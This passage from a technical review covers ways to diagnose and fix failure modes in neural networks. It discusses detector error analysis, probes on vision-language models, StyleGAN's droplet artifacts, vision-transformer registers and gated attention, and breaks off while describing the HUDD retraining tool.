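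Success is harder to interpret, because a large network can memorise examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. It is better to train the copy on half of the failing cases and test it on the other half. The engineer also has to mix in correctly handled cases from other classes, because if every case is a five, the copy can get them all right by always answering "five". If the copy does well on the test half and still reads the other digits correctly, the inputs contain enough information and the architecture can use it, so the likely cause is the original training data or the objective.

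### Replacing one component's output

Many systems work in stages or give answers with several parts. An engineer can replace one stage's output, or one part of the answer, with the correct one and measure how much the final result improves. For example, each detection from an object detector includes a class and a box, and either can be wrong.

Hoiem and colleagues studied two detectors that were among the best of their time, on a public collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. They measured how well a detected box fits the true one by its overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They sorted the most confident false alarms into four types:

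- poor localisation, where a box of the right class has an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5, or repeats an earlier detection
- confusion with a similar object, such as a cat detected as a dog
- confusion with a dissimilar object, such as a person detected as a bottle because the outlines are alike
- confusion with the background

They then calculated how much the detectors' average precision would rise if they removed each type. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all confidence thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. For vehicles, the background caused 23% of one detector's confident false alarms and 24% of the other's. Removing all of these would have raised average precision by only about 0.04. Better localisation and fewer confusions between similar objects offered the largest gains. The simple calculation with e and s does not apply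 to scores like average precision, so the engineer has to make the replacement and recompute the score.

Hoiem and colleagues also found that a detector can be very sensitive to a condition that hardly affects its overall score. On a version of average precision adjusted to make groups with different numbers of objects comparable, one detector scored 0.49 on aeroplanes in full view and 0.00 on heavily hidden ones. Yet detecting hidden objects of all kinds as well as visible ones would have raised the overall score by only about 0.05, because hidden objects were rare. Detecting objects of every size as well as those of the detectors' best size would have raised it by about 0.17, although the researchers caution that the smallest objects are hard for any detector. They worried that people would abandon useful work on a single failure mode because it barely moved the overall score.

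The 2014 detector R-CNN shows how this kind of analysis can lead to a change. It takes regions of a photograph that may contain an object, runs each through a neural network, and classifies it from the resulting features. Using Hoiem and colleagues' tool, its builders found that poor localisation accounted for a much larger share of errors in R-CNN than in an older type of detector. The features were evidently good at telling objects apart, but the boxes often did not fit the objects. The builders suspected two causes. The regions came from a general-purpose method that did not look for any particular object, and the network had first learned to classify whole images, which tends to make it less sensitive to an object's exact position.

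They added bounding-box regression, a step that uses a linear formula to predict a better box from the features of a region. Mean average precision, the average over all 20 kinds of object, rose from 54.2% to 58.5% on the 2007 photographs and from 50.2% to 53.7% on a 2010 set. When they repeated the error analysis, many of the localisation errors had gone. The older detector already had a similar step. The new step left both suspected causes in place, so in some ways it resembles a correction layer, although the builders chose it because they knew what kind of error they had to fix.

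A less visible choice mattered about as much. Training R-CNN's classifiers required a limit on how much a region could overlap an object and still count as background. The developers tried several limits and chose 0.3. A limit of 0.5 lowered mean average precision by 5 points, and a limit of 0 lowered it by 4. Sorting the errors by type would not have pointed clearly to this rule.

Bolya and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 with six error types, including objects that the detector misses altogether. They correct one type at a time, always starting from the original output. Some earlier tools instead kept each correction in place while making the next, which exaggerates the importance of whichever type comes last. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections, of which 50 are correct, 25 mistake background for an object and 25 are duplicates, so its precision is 50%. Removing either type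 of error alone raises precision to about 67%, a gain of 17 points. But if the engineer removes one type and then the other, the first removal adds 17 points and the second adds 33, so whichever type is removed second looks more important.

### Looking for the information inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that an engineer trains on the activations of one layer while leaving the network unchanged. If a probe can predict a car's colour from a layer's activations, that layer contains information about the colour. The engineer can train a separate probe on each layer to see where the information appears and whether later layers lose it.

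Researchers have often used probes on vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns an image into numbers and a language model answers questions about it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how these models read diagrams, uses separate probes for the vision encoder, the language model's processing of the image and its processing of the question. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses probes to distinguish chart-reading failures in which the encoder does not represent a data point's position from those in which it does but the language model fails to extract it. The test charts place objects at combinations of horizontal and vertical position that do not appear in the probe's training charts, so the probe cannot succeed by memorizing combinations.

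In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used over 6,000 images to look for evidence of an object and its colour, material or shape in two small models. They concluded that most errors occurred when the model had encoded the evidence but failed to use it. This suggests changing how the language model finds and uses visual information rather than replacing the vision encoder.

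A probe can be right by luck, which matters when estimating how often the information is present. Suppose a probe has to choose among four colours. It is always right when the layer contains the colour, and otherwise guesses and is right a quarter of the time. If the layer contains the colour in a share u of the failing images, the probe's accuracy is

u + (1 − u)/4

An accuracy of 70% therefore means u is 60%. A real probe will sometimes miss information that is there, which would make the true share higher. Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds on the true rate to allow for imperfect probes.

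Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 test items for which altering the image barely affected one model's answers. Probes on the vision encoders of six models could tell the altered images from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, far more often than the models' answers changed. This suggests that the encoders capture the change but the rest of the model does not use it. However, an encoder could capture the fact that an image has changed and still miss the detail needed to answer the question.

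A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Engineers often average the activations from all parts of an image before training a probe, and the average may hide which colour belongs to which object. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that poor results from averaged features do not prove that the separate parts lack the information. Engineers should try a probe that keeps the parts separate before deciding to replace the encoder.

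### Locating a fault with a second model

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to locate faults by comparing an image classifier with CLIP, the model of images and captions that Domino uses for its embeddings. Their classifier, a ResNet18, has an encoder that turns an image into 512 numbers and a head that turns those numbers into scores for ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog. The method works in four steps:

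1. Take the images that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right.
2. Learn a map that converts the encoder's 512 numbers, z, into an approximation of CLIP's own embedding of the same image. The map has the form Mz + d, where M is a table of weights and d a list of offsets.
3. Let CLIP choose the class from the converted numbers.
4. If CLIP still gets the class right, the encoder kept the necessary information, so assign the error to the head. If CLIP now gets it wrong, assign the error to the encoder.

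The classifier was 96.73% accurate on 5,000 test images, misclassifying 163. CLIP classified 145 of those 163 correctly. The method assigned 61 of the 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. When the researchers made tiny changes to the images to cause errors, the method assigned 93% of the errors to the encoder, so different failure modes in the same network may have different origins.

To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged known parts of the classifier by randomising some of its weights. They also damaged one block of layers inside the encoder and ran the analysis twice, first with that block in the encoder and then with the dividing line moved to put it in the head.

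| Damaged part | Errors assigned to the encoder | Errors assigned to the head | Assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 | 91% |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 | 98% |
| One block, as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 | 28% |
| The same block, as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 | 90% |

The method works well in the first two tests, but in the third it attributes most of the errors to the undamaged head. Moving the dividing line shifts the results in the right direction, and the researchers leave more precise localisation to future work. The damage was also severe enough in every test that the classifier got at least 85% of the test images wrong, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the method can locate the subtle faults behind the original 145 errors.

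The classifier's head is linear, so it computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The map and CLIP's comparison with captions together amount to another linear classifier on the same numbers. A head error therefore shows only that a head with different weights would have classified that image correctly, not that one new set of weights could correct all 84 images without causing errors on others. Retraining the head and counting the errors would answer this and take little compute, but the study does not include this step.

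Hu and colleagues also used CLIP to describe what the encoder had failed to represent. For trucks, the encoder errors differed most from correctly classified images on comparisons that involved wheels or text, such as whether an image is more like "wheels" than "tail". The rates at which these comparisons held mostly differed by 25 to 45 percentage points. But only eight truck images were encoder errors, so a single image can shift the rate for that group by 12.5 points. More truck images would need to be examined before this result could justify retraining on them.

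The choice of second model limits which failures an engineer can study. The version of CLIP in the study was only 14.8% accurate when the researchers changed the brightness of the images, so it would be a poor reference for a classifier that fails on dark images. The study also covers only one classifier and one dataset.

### How practitioners trace failures

Engineers do not necessarily use any of these tests. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked with machine learning in companies and public organisations, and gave them an imaginary task. In the task, an intern has trained a network on photographs from the web to recognise rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, for a system to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The participants saw an overall accuracy score, a confusion matrix and some example images, and had to explain how they would decide whether the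 network was ready to use.

Most participants worked by trial and error. They looked at the mistakes, guessed at a cause, changed something and checked whether the results improved. Only three first tested a guess by finding or editing images to isolate the suspected feature. One suspected that the network relied on the colour white in kitchens and would mask everything that was not white to see whether the network's confidence rose. Balayn and colleagues think such tests would probably be more efficient than retraining for every guess, but participants found them difficult to carry out.

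More experienced participants began with the architecture and the number of images in each class, and looked at the content of the images last. Less experienced participants mostly suspected the data because they knew less about other possible causes, and some wrongly assumed that better data would fix every failure. Either habit can delay finding the cause. In this task, the researchers had planted several faults in the image content, such as a television in every living room and in no other kind of room.

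The participants focused on wrong answers in the test set and often overlooked failures it could not reveal. The web photographs were bright and professional, while blind users would take ordinary pictures of their own homes. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot show how much this difference matters. Only two participants worried about changes such as poor lighting, and only six about unnoticed, confident mistakes. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewers raised the subject.

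None of the 18 interviewees had a precise way to judge how serious a failure was. Some left the decision to the client, and others tolerated mistakes that were rare or that a person might also make. These rules are risky when users may be unable to tell that the system is wrong. The interviewees were describing what they would do in an imaginary case, and they might be more careful with a real model. But none mentioned learning a procedure for tracing failures during their education, and most had developed their own from experience and from colleagues.

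## Architecture changes that began with visible faults

The R-CNN paper chose its change after counting types of error. Other researchers have started from something odd in an image that a network generated or in a visualisation of its activations. Most of the cases below began that way and led to a new architecture. The last one, on language models, began with a systematic comparison of designs.

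### Coarse filters in an early image classifier

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to improve on AlexNet, a network that had set a record on ImageNet the year before. AlexNet's first layer slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter covered 11 by 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

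First-layer filters are easy to print as small pictures. For later layers, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an activation back to the pixels that produced it. The method keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations roughly in reverse. Some steps pass on only the largest value in each small region, so the method records where each value came from and puts it back there.

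The pictures showed two faults. The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the second layer contained false patterns known as aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the long stride between filter readings. A filter that takes a reading every 4 pixels can get the same series of readings from stripes that repeat every 5 pixels as from stripes that repeat every 20, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Taking a reading every 2 pixels produces a different series for each set of stripes.

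Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. In new visualizations, the first-layer features were more distinct, fewer of them were inactive, and the aliasing was gone. The network's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among its five best guesses, also fell on the 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
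| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| With smaller filters and a shorter stride | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The same, with larger middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The drop from 18.1% to 16.5% amounts to about 800 images. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from removing the aliasing, because Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and stride together. Their model also had full connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet had sparse ones. They did not test the changes one at a time or report which images the new network got right.

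For comparison, the last row of the table shows that making the middle layers larger lowered the top-5 error by another half a point, although no picture had suggested that those layers were too small.

Interpreting pictures of features also depends on the viewer's judgement. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, calls this a major limitation because the people who invented the method are usually the ones who interpret the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus did check some of their pictures by covering parts of an image with a grey square. A feature's activity fell sharply when the square hid the region that its picture had highlighted.

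However, a first layer can look unusual without being faulty. In the network from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), the striped edge detectors that researchers usually expect in the first layer appeared in the third layer instead. Zeiler and Fergus's method failed to produce recognisable pictures for that network's higher layers.

### Droplets in generated faces

StyleGAN is an NVIDIA image generator best known for realistic faces. Most of its images contained a blemish that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found that the droplet was present inside the network even when it was hard to see in the final image. It appeared in every feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces) starting at 64-by-64 resolution, and grew stronger at higher resolutions.

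This was puzzling because StyleGAN trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real photographs. The discriminator should have learned to recognise such a regular blemish, and the generator should then have learned to avoid it.

Karras and colleagues suspected that the droplets came from a normalisation step, which rescales each feature map separately so that its values have a standard average and spread. This erases information about the maps' relative strengths. A very large value at a single point can preserve some control over a map's strength. Suppose a map has 4,096 values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one of them rises to 192, the standard deviation becomes about 3.2, and dividing by it shrinks the rest of the map to about a third of its strength. The height of the spike therefore controls the strength of the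 rest of the map, and the spike appears in the image as a droplet.

To test this, the researchers removed the normalisation, and the droplets disappeared completely. With the normalisation in place, the droplet failed to form in perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were badly corrupted, as one would expect if the later layers depended on the spike.

*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also traces the blemish to activations that grow selectively larger. It adds that the normalisation alone does not produce the blemish, because style-transfer networks use the same kind of step and don't have it. The effect builds up as the signal passes through StyleGAN's successive resolutions.

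Simply leaving the normalisation out would have been the easiest change, and it even improved the standard quality score slightly. But StyleGAN lets users apply different styles to different layers, such as one for the pose and another for the colours. A style works by scaling feature maps, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and without normalisation the later layers cannot cope with the result. Karras and colleagues therefore moved the rescaling from the feature maps to the filter weights:

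w″ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢwᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢₖ (sᵢwᵢⱼₖ)² + ε)

Here w is a weight, i indexes the layer's input maps, j its output maps and k the positions within a filter. The style multiplies input map i by sᵢ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an output map has two weights, 3 and 4, and the style changes neither, the divisor is 5 and the new weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the style doubles both inputs, the divisor doubles too, so the new weights are still 0.6 and 0.8.

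The divisor is the standard deviation the output would have if the inputs were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1. It depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike in the feature map cannot change it and therefore no longer serves a purpose. The droplets disappeared, and users could still mix styles.

The usual measure of quality for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a classifier computes from generated images with those it computes from real ones. Perceptual path length measures how much an image changes when the generator's input changes slightly. Lower values are better for both. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

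| | Faces, before | Faces, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Perceptual path length | 212 | 175 | 1,485 | 862 |
| Precision | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Recall | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.488 |

Removing a blemish that had affected most of the images barely changed the FID on faces, although the score did improve on cars. A team that judged changes only by the FID on faces would have had no reason to keep this one. Karras and colleagues think FID misses such faults because its classifier relies more on texture than on shape. They show two cat generators with the same FID of 8.53, one of which draws cat-shaped objects more often. They illustrate the droplets with example images and activations but don't count them before and after the change. The examples are probably enough for a fault this regular.

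### Teeth that stay in place

StyleGAN had another fault that was easiest to see in motion. When a generated face turned, the teeth or eyes sometimes stayed in place and then jumped to a new position. Karras and colleagues attributed this to progressive growing, a training method that starts with small images and adds layers for higher resolutions one at a time. Each new layer is temporarily the last, so it has to produce the finest detail that its resolution allows. They believe this leaves too much fine detail in the middle of the finished network and ties features to particular positions.

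They replaced progressive growing with new generator and discriminator architectures that train at full resolution from the start. They tried three designs for each network, nine combinations in all. The results separate the effect of dropping progressive growing from that of the new architectures:

| | FID, faces | Path length, faces | FID, cars | Path length, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive growing, old architectures | 4.34 | 123 | 3.43 | 651 |
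| No progressive growing, old architectures | 4.32 | 265 | 3.75 | 905 |
| No progressive growing, new architectures | 3.31 | 125 | 3.19 | 471 |

Dropping progressive growing did not improve the FID on faces and made it worse on cars. The improvement came from the new architectures, which the team found by comparing designs. The stuck teeth were a good reason to look for a replacement, but the team couldn't tell from them which replacement would work.

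The evidence for the cause of the stuck features is also weaker than it is for the droplets. Karras and colleagues show that the middle layers of the old network contain more fine detail than those of the final new one, but the two networks differ in many other ways. They illustrate the fault in a video but do not measure how often it occurs.

The researchers made a third discovery when they plotted how much each resolution contributed to the final image. The highest resolution contributed less than they expected. When they looked at the images again, most resembled sharpened 512 by 512 pixel images rather than true 1,024 by 1,024 ones. They suspected that the top layers were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps in layers with resolutions of 64 by 64 and above. This lowered the FID on faces from 3.31 to 2.84. Enlarging the original StyleGAN in the same way lowered its FID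 from 4.40 to 3.98, so the diagnosis seems to hold for both networks.

### Bright spots in the background

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. In the attention step of each layer, every token receives a weighted mix of information from the others. An extra token, the class token, summarizes the whole image. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch.

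*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) began with a disappointing result from LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without any labels. LOST worked well with the features of a vision transformer called DINO, but much less well with those of the newer DINOv2, which was strong on other tasks. The attention maps of DINOv2 had bright spots in plain areas of background, as did those of most other vision transformers that the researchers examined.

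The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms, where a token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens formed around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes and tended to occur at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

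The researchers then trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what information they held:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the photograph | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The ImageNet class of the photograph | 65.8% | 69.0% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patches and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to find patches with little useful content and reuse those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image. The reused tokens lose information about their own patches, which matters for tasks such as outlining objects.

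If this explanation is right, a network given spare tokens should store the information there instead. The researchers added extra tokens, which they called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. In models trained this way, the high-norm patches disappeared, and the information they had held moved to the registers. On the aircraft photographs, a probe on the high-norm patches of a model without registers was 73.3% accurate, while a probe on the register of a matching model with one register was 71.1% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary patches barely changed between the two models.

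One register was enough to clear the attention maps, but the researchers used four because more registers helped on some tasks. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. LOST's score is the percentage of images in which it locates an object correctly. On one set of photographs, registers raised this score from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, a network trained on labelled images. The score for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1, although its high-norm patches had also gone. LOST used a part of OpenCLIP's attention step that already filtered out these patches, so removing them could improve the score only a little.

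Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the high-norm tokens. They explained what the tokens do, which was enough to choose a remedy, but not why the original DINO lacks these tokens.

The norm may also fail to identify every faulty token. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that some have a low norm. Which tokens count as outliers also depends on the cut-off. Darcet and colleagues chose 150 because the norms in their model fell into two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so it will find outliers even in models where the norms do not form separate groups.

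### The same fault without retraining

Registers have to be in place during training, and retraining a large vision model is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the units that create the high-norm tokens. In one version of OpenCLIP, the tokens appeared right after one step in layer 6, and fewer than ten units in that step were consistently very active at the affected patches.

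To find such units automatically, the researchers averaged each unit's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and kept the units with the highest averages. They then tested whether these units cause the fault by copying each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and setting the unit's activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random units had little effect.

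Jiang and colleagues base their remedy on this test. They add one blank token to the input and move the activations to it, which keeps the patches clean without changing any of the network's weights. The table shows their results for DINOv2 next to those of Darcet and colleagues. The two papers used different versions of DINOv2, so scores can be compared only within each paper.

| | LOST | Labelling each pixel (ADE20k) | ImageNet accuracy |
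|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues, no registers | 35.3 | 46.6 | 84.3% |
| Darcet and colleagues, trained registers | 55.4 | 47.9 | 84.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, no registers | 32.2 | 48.2 | 86.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained registers | 56.2 | 49.1 | 86.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, added token without retraining | 53.8 | 49.1 | 86.3% |

The added token achieves nearly everything that trained registers do, and it gives better evidence about the cause. Two separately trained networks differ in all their weights, so some of the difference between them could be chance. Jiang and colleagues compare the same network with and without the activations moved, so the rise from 32.2 to 53.8 must come from moving them.

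They also found that setting the units to zero everywhere, instead of moving their activity to a new token, reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance by about 20%. This showed that the network was using the bright spots, even though they looked like a defect.

When the researchers added a token to the vision encoder of a model that answers questions about images, its attention maps became easier to read, but its average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

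This remedy is a redesign that needs no retraining. The researchers tested it mainly on two models, and it depends on finding a small group of units that cause the fault, which other models may not have.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

In late 2023, some of the best vision-language models still failed on simple questions, such as whether a dog was facing left or right. Many open ones used CLIP as their vision encoder, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) examined whether CLIP was losing the details needed to answer such questions.

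The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically but DINOv2 does not. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They looked at the pairs, noted the differences that CLIP had missed, and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

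People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model can score below chance because, if it cannot tell the two images apart, it tends to give the same answer for both, and one of those answers will be wrong.

GPT-4 then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
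- the presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity
- position and context
- colour and appearance
- structure
- text
- viewpoint

The researchers tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger models and more training data helped only with colour and state. The best score for orientation was 26.7%, or four pairs out of 15. A single pair changes the score by nearly 7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

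To connect these failures to the combined models, the researchers compared scores across the nine patterns. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models that use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is suggestive, but with only nine points, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93.

Changing the encoder is a more direct test and was also the proposed remedy. LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, uses a small network called an adapter to pass CLIP's features to a language model. The researchers first blended CLIP's features with those of DINOv2 in different proportions. They then tried interleaving, in which each encoder has its own adapter and the language model receives alternating tokens from the two. The table compares scores on the pairs with scores on an instruction-following benchmark.

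| Model | Image features | Pairs correct | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | Blend, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | Interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP only | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Interleaved | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Blending the features improved vision but made the model worse at following instructions, probably because CLIP learned from captions and its features are easier for a language model to use. Interleaving the features avoided this problem in LLaVA. A version of LLaVA with higher resolution and even more image tokens scored only 6.0%, so additional tokens alone do not explain the gain.

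The results for the stronger LLaVA-1.5 are less impressive. Its score rose by 3.3 points, or five more pairs out of 150, to barely above chance, and its instruction following fell by 2 points. The change clearly helped the weaker model but left most of the problem unsolved.

The test also favours DINOv2, because the researchers selected pairs that DINOv2 can tell apart. They report similar improvements with features from two other vision-only models, which makes this bias less of a concern. Retraining CLIP with different data or a different objective might address the cause more directly, but that would take far more computation than training an adapter.

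Veikherman and colleagues probed two small models and found that most errors occurred after the encoder had captured the evidence, so the encoder is not always at fault. The two findings are compatible, because pairs selected for being nearly identical in CLIP are the cases where the encoder is most likely to be the problem.

The GPT-4V and Gemini scores date from October to December 2023. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores do not show how current models would do on the same pairs.

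### Gated attention in language models

Language models have a fault much like the bright spots in vision transformers. Many of their attention steps give a large share of the weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to a step, the weight has to go to some token, and the first one is always available.

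Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a change that nearly eliminates the sink, but they weren't looking for one. They wanted to know what gates contribute to a network. A gate multiplies a signal by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the signal, X is the input to the attention layer, W holds the gate's learned weights, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the gate's value for some part of the signal is 0.05, only 5% of that part gets through.

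Qiu and colleagues started from the scores of an earlier design, which used gates to choose between several versions of an attention component. The design kept most of its advantage when they left it with only one version, so the gate itself seemed to help even with nothing to choose between. They then compared over 30 variants, which differed in where the gate was placed, how finely it acted and how it combined with the signal.

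Most of the comparison used a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
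| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| More attention heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| Four more expert subnetworks | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate on the attention output, one value per number | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| Gate on the attention output, one value per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the keys, which help to set the attention weights | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2 |

An attention layer runs several attention steps, or heads, in parallel. One gate value per head gave most of the benefit with fewer than 2 million extra parameters. Enlarging the model helped less, so the advantage comes from the gate rather than the extra parameters. A gate on the keys barely improved perplexity, so the gate's position matters a lot.

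The attention maps were examined after the comparison. On average across layers, the first token received 46.7% of the attention in a model without gates and 4.8% in a model with gates. In one layer, the share fell from 83% to 4%. This fits the usual explanation, since a head with nothing to add can close its gate instead of sending its attention to the first token.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the better scores to two other effects. Without a gate, the last two operations of an attention head are both linear, so together they amount to a single, limited linear operation. A gate between them lets the head compute more. The gates also tend to stay nearly closed, which filters out information irrelevant to the current token. The weaker sink may therefore be partly a by-product of gating, which helps for other reasons. Models with gates also scored over 10 points higher on a benchmark of long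 texts, and they remained stable during faster training that made ungated models unstable.

This change came from comparison, though inspection helped explain it. Someone who began with the attention maps might have thought of the same gate, since it follows quite naturally from the explanation of the sink, but they would still have needed experiments to decide where to put it.

### What the successful cases have in common

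In several of these cases, the fault was useful to the network. The droplet carried information about signal strength, the high-norm patches stored information about the whole image, and the first token absorbed excess attention. The remedies gave the network a better way to do the same thing or removed the need to do it. Faces generated without droplets were corrupted, and OpenCLIP's performance dropped, which suggests that suppressing the fault alone can do harm.

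With the coarse filters and the confused image pairs, by contrast, an early part of the network discarded details that later parts needed, and the remedy was to preserve more of those details.

Almost all of these faults also appeared across very different inputs. The droplet was in nearly every image, and the high-norm patches occurred in models trained with labels, with captions and with neither. A fault that persists when the data and the objective change gives much more reason to suspect the architecture than a fault limited to one kind of input, such as failure on collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

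Few of the researchers began by grouping errors. They mostly looked at activations or the network's raw output. Except with the confused image pairs, they did not define a set of failure cases and count how many the new design resolved. These examples support redesigning a network after inspecting it more than they support sorting its errors into failure modes first.

They are also weak evidence of how often inspection leads to a better network, because researchers tend to publish the changes that worked. Suppose 100 teams notice a fault and redesign their networks, and 20 of them succeed. If 15 of the successful teams publish, but only 4 of the other 80 do, then 15 of the 19 published papers (79%) will describe a success, even though only 20% of the teams succeeded.

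Selection can also happen within a project. Zeiler and Fergus report only one new combination of filter size and stride, so a reader cannot tell whether they tried others first. Karras and colleagues, who are unusually open about the scale of their work, report that the whole project used 132 megawatt-hours of electricity. Training the final model for faces took 0.68 megawatt-hours, or about 0.5%. Much of the rest presumably went on other datasets and necessary comparisons, but some must have gone on abandoned ideas.

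The failures that do get published mostly appear as rows in the tables of successful papers, such as the gate on the keys or the removal of progressive growing without new architectures. They are valuable because they show that a reasonable idea can achieve nothing. To measure what inspection adds, researchers would have to give one team the pictures and another only the scores, give both the same amount of computing, and compare the networks they produce. None of these papers includes such an experiment.

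## Changing training data and objectives in response to described failures

An engineer can often fix a failure mode by changing the training data or objective while keeping the architecture the same. This also makes it easier to measure how much a description of the failures helps, because a team can train the same network several times, with and without data chosen from the description, and compare the results.

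### From a description to a rule

To fix a described failure such as "misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain," an engineer has to turn the description into a specific change to the training data or the objective. The engineer could collect more X-rays of such patients, generate them by editing the drains out of existing images, or correct the labels of those already in the training set. The engineer could also change the objective to give these patients more weight, as in group reweighting, or to penalize particular outputs.

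The new training data usually has to cover more than the failures. If an engineer adds 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains, all from one hospital, the network can lower its objective by learning to recognise that hospital's scanner. Adding 500 X-rays of healthy patients without drains from the same hospital removes this shortcut, because the scanner no longer predicts the answer. The engineer also has to keep training on the original data, or the network may get worse at things it used to do well.

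### Selecting images that resemble past failures

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have built several tools that follow this procedure for networks in cars, such as those that detect where a driver is looking. The first was HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, describe how it works:

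1. For each failing image, HUDD calculates how much each unit in each layer contributed to the network's output. The values for one layer form a heatmap.
2. It clusters the images by the distance between their heatmaps, separately for each layer, and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.
3. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common.
4. The engineer supplies a pool of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those that lie close to the clusters.
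5. The engineer labels only the selected images.
6. HUDD balances the newly labelled images across the clusters and retrains the network on them together with the original training images.

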